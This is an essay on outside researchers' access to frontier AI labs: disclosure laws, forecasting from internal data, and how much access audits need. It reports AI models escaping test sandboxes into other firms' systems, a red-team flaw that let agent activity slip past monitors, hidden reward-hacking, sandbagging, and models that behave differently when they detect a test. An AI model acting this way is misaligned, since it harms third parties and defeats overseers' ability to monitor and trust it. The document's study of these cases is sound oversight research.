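# Whether independent researchers need a law to see inside frontier AI labs

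## What do outsiders want to see inside an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best in the world by no more than a year. Anyone with an internet connection can use these companies' products, but few people outside a lab know how it trained a model, what its safety tests found or what the model has been doing inside the company. Internal information is whatever a lab knows but does not publish. Academics, officials and reporters want more of it than they get, and they disagree about whether getting it will take a law.

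The question became more pressing once labs began using their own models, often unreleased ones, in their research and operations, a practice called internal deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This did not happen in a product that outsiders could have tried beforehand.

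### What the labs know and do not publish

The most obvious things outsiders want to see are unreleased models. A lab usually has a stronger model in internal use than the one it sells, and *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that developers will keep some dangerous systems for internal use only. The essay *Model access for third parties* estimates that the best internal models are likely three to six months ahead of the public ones. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

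Outsiders also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. Researchers can compare them to see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys labs on their safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that early copies matter because a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems during internal use. Outsiders want training data too, which labs have guarded more closely. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that leading developers withheld it for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

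Outsiders also want to see logs of internal AI use. When a lab sets an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) to work on its code, the lab can keep a transcript of the agent's commands and their results. After the Hugging Face break-in, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 of these transcripts at OpenAI, using AI systems for much of the reading. Such transcripts show what agents did when nobody outside the lab was watching, though the two groups estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the set they reviewed.

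Labs publish some safety test results, usually in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, but outsiders lack the material behind the published figures. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that the automatic monitors watching its agents have catch rates above 80%. Readers cannot check that number without the test cases and the raw results, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* makes the same complaint about labs' internal safety testing in general. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

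A lab keeps incident records of what went wrong and how it responded. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models, during cybersecurity tests, reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into the live systems of three organisations. The company did not notice at first. A public statement can include these facts, but the internal record should also contain the times, the alarms that failed and the decisions staff made afterwards. An investigator needs those details to judge whether the lab responded quickly enough.

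Some knowledge is never written down. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, with the company's agreement, and found that changing one software setting made the system mislabel agent activity, which the monitors would then probably miss. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The engineers who build such systems have that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues also expect that employees may mention to a visitor worries they have not raised with management.

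Labs could not publish all of this. A description of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon is itself hazardous. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential and that most readers would need an expert to interpret them. They propose letting qualified people see the material in private and publish their conclusions.

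### Who is asking

Academics choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they tend to have the least access. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get access to a suitable model. One example was the study of behaviour that only the most capable models show.

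Non-profit evaluators test a lab's models or practices, usually under an agreement with the lab. METR is the best known, and can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access like an employee's.

A paid auditor checks whether a lab complies with a rule or with its own policy, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts. Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. A long-standing weakness of this arrangement is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of funding audits.

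Some outside testers work for governments, including Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI had testing agreements with five companies by the time of the Tech Policy Press article. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff answered informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers in its paper on secure outside access, leaving out regulators and law enforcement. Treating government bodies separately makes sense because a state, unlike a university, can compel a lab to grant a request.

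Journalists have no agreement with anyone and depend on people willing to talk, which is how the story about the testing centre's staff came out. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, adds workers and their unions to this list, as people affected by AI systems.

An independent researcher, in the strict sense, is someone outside the labs who chooses the question, takes no payment for the answer and is free to publish it. Most academics meet that test. Evaluators meet it only as far as their agreements with the lab allow, and the terms can be restrictive. OpenAI's own account of its external testing describes confidentiality and publication terms that govern the work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had seven questions, which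 the parties had agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could remove non-public passages from the report before publication. Such terms don't make the findings wrong, but they do mean that a lab can admit evaluators while independent researchers stay outside. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred people, welcomes the labs' invitations but asks for embedding to add to broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

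### Two ways to describe access

Access can vary in depth. With black-box access, a researcher sends a model inputs and sees its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the researcher can also see the model's weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model), its architecture and the computations between input and output. Goyal and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. With grey-box access, which falls between them, a researcher might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word but not the weights.

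How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. In NTIA's examples, inputs and outputs may be enough to test a model for unlawful discrimination, but estimating the damage a thief could do with a stolen model requires everything the thief would have. Both tests concern access to a model, but much of a lab's internal information is not in any model. Even all the weights of the system that attacked Hugging Face would not show a researcher which of OpenAI's monitors had been switched on.

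The other difference is legal. A lab grants voluntary access by choice and can narrow or withdraw it. A disclosure duty legally requires the lab to report specified facts to the public or to a government. An access right entitles outsiders to examine the lab's systems, records or staff directly. Bank examiners in the United States have this kind of right over banks, and the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access, in certain circumstances, to data held by very large online platforms.

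People often confuse the last two, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows why they should be kept separate. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The lab carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself. The provision gives a professor who wonders how the lab reached its conclusion no right to see the full assessment or the logs, or to interview the engineers. A law could also do the reverse, by letting inspectors see everything but publish none of it.

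### Four positions

Some people think voluntary access is enough, because labs already let outsiders test their models, have commercial reasons to earn trust, and can change the terms faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with government testers although no rule required it. The writer Adam Thierer comes close to this view. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) summarises his position as being that government should enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

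A second camp argues that a special law for AI labs would add cost and confusion for little gain, because courts, agencies and legislatures can already force companies to disclose facts through lawsuits, investigations, hearings and subpoenas. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wants to discipline the industry through product liability instead of an approval regime. In *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, the campaign group Americans for Prosperity says existing agencies should enforce existing laws before anyone writes new ones.

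Supporters of a disclosure duty argue that the labs hold the facts and should have to report them regularly and in a set form, even if nothing has gone wrong and no one has sued. They differ over who should read the reports. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes that labs file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to publish certain information about how they train their models.

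The fourth position is that researchers should have a right to look for themselves. A lab that writes its own report decides what to measure and what to leave out, and only someone free to choose where to look is likely to find what the lab missed. In its response to NTIA, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked the government to "mandate access to the technical infrastructure" of consequential AI systems. A Stanford research centre made a much weaker recommendation, that access for researchers be mandated but require the provider's consent. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates requested something weaker still, a safe harbour, which protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans but doesn't give them access to internal information.

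These positions can overlap. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter welcome access by invitation and also want its conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced".

### Necessary, or sufficient?

The argument over a law involves two separate questions. The first is whether researchers would fail to get the access they need without a law. Some access clearly doesn't require one, since no statute compelled OpenAI to hand over the o3 checkpoints or Anthropic to let METR attack its monitors. It is harder to tell whether a law is needed when an academic has no invitation, a lab would rather not take part, or the findings are embarrassing.

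The other question is whether a law would be enough for outsiders to learn what they need to know. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory incident reporting in California because SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly. An access right could fail for a different reason, if the researchers who held it lacked the money or computing power to use it. So one can consistently think that researchers will never see enough without a law and that a law alone would still leave them seeing very little.

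## Does foreseeing AI's effects require information only the labs hold?

Governments and employers have to plan for AI's effects, and a finance ministry would budget differently if it expected AI to do most office work in two years instead of twenty. Some people argue that nobody outside the labs can forecast these effects well. Labs use their strongest models internally before selling them, and how fast AI improves depends largely on how much those models speed up the labs' own research. Outsiders can't see the unreleased models or measure the speedup, so their forecasts rest on old or incomplete evidence.

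At least one lab accepts much of this. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its researchers' use of coding agents, OpenAI wrote that disclosing risks and incidents is not enough, and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the labs.

### What outsiders miss

Few people dispute that labs use their best models before outsiders do. Anthropic has stated that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). A lead of three to six months matters more for some forecasts than for others. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro almost 159 in March 2026, a gain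 of slightly more than a point a month. At that pace, the lead amounts to about four to seven points. GPT-5.2 Pro scored five points higher than GPT-5, so an outsider is working with something like the previous version of the technology.

Knowing what unreleased models can do hardly affects a forecast for 2040, but it can matter a great deal to someone who has to secure a bank's computers, because abilities don't always rise smoothly. Anthropic found a large jump in hacking ability in Mythos while the model was still unreleased, and in that case the company chose to disclose it.

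It is harder to establish how much AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. METR staff who examined internal data at Anthropic estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.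 AI probably already has a large influence on the pace, but the METR staff, who had weeks of access, could not measure that influence with much confidence.

Anthropic's public statements gave readers less information than METR received. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. After seeing the private material, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's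 July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. An outside forecaster can therefore use METR's conclusion but cannot rework it under different assumptions.

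Internal data can lead outsiders to expect slower change, as it did in one case. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

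Part of the gap arises because benchmarks favour neat problems that a computer can mark, while a researcher's daily work is messier. Naam's comparison therefore does not show that anyone scored the benchmarks wrongly. It also contains little Anthropic data, because Anthropic had released less, and Naam lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. Still, he could not have made the comparison from public models. Naam, who thinks AI will progress much more slowly than the well-known forecasts predict, wants labs to publish more. METR, whose chart he criticises, has also set out what further data would help.

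### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The clearest recent case of internal information changing what outsiders could calculate came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test set, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages −log *p* over all *N* tokens:

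L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

L is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

These are real loss values from OpenAI's record. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in staff Slack threads. Anyone reading those threads had good reason to expect a change in mathematics before most mathematicians did. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative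 abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody knows which.

Two days after the post, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated the trend for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5, measuring each one's loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out of the fit an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had put on the chart.

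The new line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope. The old line is shallow partly because loss changed very little for a long time. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss.

Before the post, outsiders could not have calculated either slope, because they would have needed results from the same test on every base model (the model as it stands after pretraining), and OpenAI's customers mostly get models that have been trained further. Many had guessed the outline, however. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) called it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also described a model called Spud, from about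 March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had, so AI need not have contributed much.

This is a good objection, and it can't be settled from the loss curve, because a backlog of human ideas and a burst of AI-assisted discovery would both bend the curve downwards. To tell them apart, we would need to know which changes to the training method produced the gains and who or what came up with them. According to 虎嗅网, some OpenAI researchers have said that key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Those are anecdotes, and the records that could confirm or correct them are still inside OpenAI.

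No law required OpenAI to publish the figures. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration", since they show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The data also supported a policy he was arguing for, that labs should agree on limits defined partly by loss. OpenAI chose the test text, the models and the date. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. A model's score also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Others asked whether OpenAI had allowed for a change in its tokenizer, which an outsider cannot check by rerunning the test.

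A disclosure duty could have produced the same curve years earlier. Checking Ord's suspicion would require more than disclosure, because someone would have to examine the test set and the models, and an outsider needs an invitation or an access right to do that.

The curve also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but anyone with a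 subscription could try them.

There is a mismatch in the other direction too. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broader measures of capability, one of them Epoch's index, did not. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, the loss data may be an early sign of gains that public tests have yet to register, or those gains may matter less than the steep line suggests. The hypothesis gives outside forecasters a better question to investigate, but they still need evidence from the labs to answer it.

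Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own, and observed that labs rarely share such data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's post as "great and rare transparency".

### What labs could report about their own use of AI

Forecasters would also like to know how models are used, which loss curves don't show. For models that do sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that labs disclose the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff. California's SB 53 does not specify which facts about internal use a lab's summaries must contain.

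One proposed measure is the share of a lab's internal inference (computing spent on running models rather than training them) that goes to its internal models. If a lab moves computing power or staff towards internal use, it is probably automating more of its research. Heavy spending on inference can also make a model much more capable than its training would suggest. Charnock and colleagues want labs to say whether their internal models belong to the same family as the public ones, because outsiders could then infer what safety training they had. They also ask for scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public tests relevant to automating AI research, but concede that these tests may soon be too easy for the best models.

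To measure supervision, labs would also report whether agents generally work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An agent that runs unsupervised for days can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops every few minutes. Forecasters can use the same numbers to judge how far a lab trusts its models with real work, which may be more informative than a benchmark.

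OpenAI chose what to report in its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which has sections on agent usage, the cost of that usage relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, lines of code changed, experiments run and the company's scores on a version of Epoch's index. Most of these measure activity, which is easy to misread. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that the figure measures how long agents ran, in units of eight hours, and not whether they discovered anything. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos, well above METR's estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving.

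Success rates are more informative than runtime. In OpenAI's November data, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. A forecaster who had only the runtime would probably predict much faster progress than one who also had the failure rates, so it matters who picks the measures.

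Labs have reasons to withhold some of this, since a sudden shift in computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors or frighten them into automating faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish normalised or high-level figures, delay sensitive details, and share the rest confidentially with regulators or trusted third parties. For benchmark scores, they propose a report with each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Confidential reports would improve a regulator's forecasts but would help university economists little unless the regulator published something from them.

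### The case that adoption decides

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the signs of AI's effects are mostly to be found outside the labs. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products across an economy. Although a model can improve overnight, a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for its mistakes and often reorganise work around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where errors are dangerous.

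They are also sceptical of inferring usefulness from test scores. A model that passes a bar exam has shown that it can do the part of a lawyer's training that is easiest to examine, but a lawyer's daily work is different from an exam. They think faster research inside a lab would not remove the limit either, because developers learn much of what they need to know only when people use a system in real settings. A forecaster who knew the loss of OpenAI's models to three decimal places would still not know when insurers will cover an AI system's medical errors, and could learn more about that from hospitals and insurers.

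Researchers can learn a lot from public evidence. Using test results alone, Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate. Epoch suggests that recent training has focused less on such restricted conditions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models to measure skills that matter for AI research, though they report that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

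Effects on jobs appear in payroll records and household surveys, which no lab owns. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers. The Yale Budget Lab, also in 2025, found no sharp break in the overall mix of American occupations since the release of ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, since young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Both predate the models of 2026, but economists can repeat the work each month without a lab's help. Payroll records don't show in detail what people use AI for, and the labs hold much of that information in their customers' usage logs.

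Narayanan debated these questions with Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of the loss data, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2025. Narayanan emphasised the friction that AI meets in the outside world. Cotra worried more that AI could first transform research inside the companies, giving the rest of society little warning from its own experience of the technology. They disagree partly about whether that could happen and partly about whether anyone outside would see it coming. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote an article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, and the two sides agreed that governments should watch for a secret acceleration of this kind.

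The adoption argument is convincing for hospitals but much less so for labs. Labs adopt models themselves, and they face unusually few obstacles because they can use a model as soon as it exists and their staff know how it works. Little of that adoption is visible in any market. Models can also affect people who haven't adopted them. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems although Hugging Face had not bought or installed them, and a model could solve a problem mathematicians had been working on without their departments having to reorganise first.

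Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about many forecasts, probably including most that a labour ministry or school system has to make. Internal information matters most for forecasts about the next year or two, and for harm that could begin inside a lab. The table sorts eight questions by where the most useful evidence is.

| Forecasting question | Where the evidence mostly lies | What would help to answer it |
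|---|---|---|
| How capable will the best public models be in three months? | Inside | Tests of models that labs already use but have not released |
| Is pretraining still accelerating? | Inside | Loss on a fixed test set, with enough detail to check the measurement |
| How much of AI research can AI do without help? | Inside | Success rates on real research tasks, records of human review |
| Could an internal agent cause serious harm before its model goes on sale? | Inside | Agent logs, monitoring records, tests of safeguards |
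| Is AI making AI progress faster overall? | Both | Research records from the labs, trends in public capability scores |
| What could a criminal do with a model on sale today? | Mostly outside | Tests of public models, reports of actual misuse |
| When will hospitals rely on AI for diagnosis? | Outside | Clinical trials, purchasing, liability rules, staff surveys |
| Will young workers in exposed occupations lose jobs? | Outside | Payroll records, vacancies, surveys of employers |

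## How much access does an outside investigation need?

For some questions, outsiders can learn nearly enough by testing the models that anyone can buy, so it matters little whether labs open up by choice or because a law makes them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. They add that such access produces evidence about the actual system under audit, works on any type of model and carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access.

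*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for giving auditors more than black-box access. As far as the public knew at the time, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access. Some in the industry preferred this arrangement. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google stated that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

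Their main argument is that a language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. An auditor can prove that a flaw exists by finding one harmful answer, but can't rule it out even after seeing a thousand harmless ones. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

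An auditor with white-box access can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. These are often nonsense strings that no human tester would think to type. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that the developer had trained it not to show. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor could only collect conversations in which the model did not seem to do this. Showing that the model's internal state contained no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't.

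Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked.

### Searching for a hidden flaw

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much an audit improves with deeper access. One way to measure this is an auditing game, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and challenge others to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model that had a hidden reward-hacking objective: it aimed to score well in training by means its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. A team with the model's weights and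 training data found it, but the team that had only an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, did not.

That is suggestive, but it is one failure by one team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The API team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which of them made the difference. In another game in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to spot models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

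A much larger comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, found the opposite. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that read or altered the model's internals did as well. One such tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

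I would not conclude from this that internals are useless.

The investigator was a small AI model, and it often failed to use good evidence. When it audited a model that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, one white-box tool picked up signs of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The best-performing tools also needed more control over the model's input text than a chat window allows, so even a black-box auditor may depend on the lab for that control. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so anyone who gets access to the weights still needs a method for reading them.

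### What extra queries can replace

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with limited access to a model's internals can make up for it with more queries or more computing capacity. They varied all three. A probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task, served as the auditor, and its number of parameters represented computing capacity. Access started at the model's final answer and extended back through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the computation.

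| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a falsified answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
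| Detect a lie | Four language models | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between the rates at which a model says yes to two groups of people:

Δ = |P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)|

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. With the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in estimating such gaps by 4 to 10 points, while access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This is because an auditor can estimate the gap by counting approvals, without looking inside the model. With *n* random queries split equally between the groups, the standard error is at most 1/√*n*, or 10 points for 100 queries and 1 point for 10,000.

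More queries did not make up for a lack of access when the developer might be cheating. In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries they made, because a false yes looks the same as a true one. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC started at 0.50 and rose on average by 0.08 with access to the model's raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first. Once the probe could see some internals, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

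The access an auditor needs here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose the false answers so that the model's confidence would not reveal them. In an easier version without that precaution, the raw score alone allowed almost perfect detection.

Lie detection fell between the other two. The researchers used transcripts in which a language model answered simple true-or-false questions, sometimes after being told to deceive. The probe did not see those instructions. The average detection score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

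How well extra transcripts made up for a lack of access to hidden layers varied greatly between models. For Qwen, the largest of the four, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, far below the 0.98 from 100 transcripts with one layer. For Mistral, the smallest, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, slightly above the 0.85 from 100 transcripts with one layer. A regulator who based an access requirement on tests of Mistral would therefore set the wrong requirement for Qwen.

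These detectors also generalised badly. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the other kinds, models picked a wrong answer to a question about weapons after the user had announced harmful intentions. The detectors did no better than chance on these lies for Llama and Mistral, and access to more of the internals made them worse. They had probably learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

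An auditor at a lab would have a harder job than Goyal and colleagues, who had thousands of examples already labelled as honest or false. Two of their three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Their figures are therefore poor guides to how many queries or layers an audit of a frontier model would need. The contrast between the tasks should be more reliable, because collecting more outputs helps an auditor answer questions about the outputs themselves but achieves little when someone may have falsified them.

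### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test results can also be misleading because some models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being in a test led the evaluator to distrust the results.

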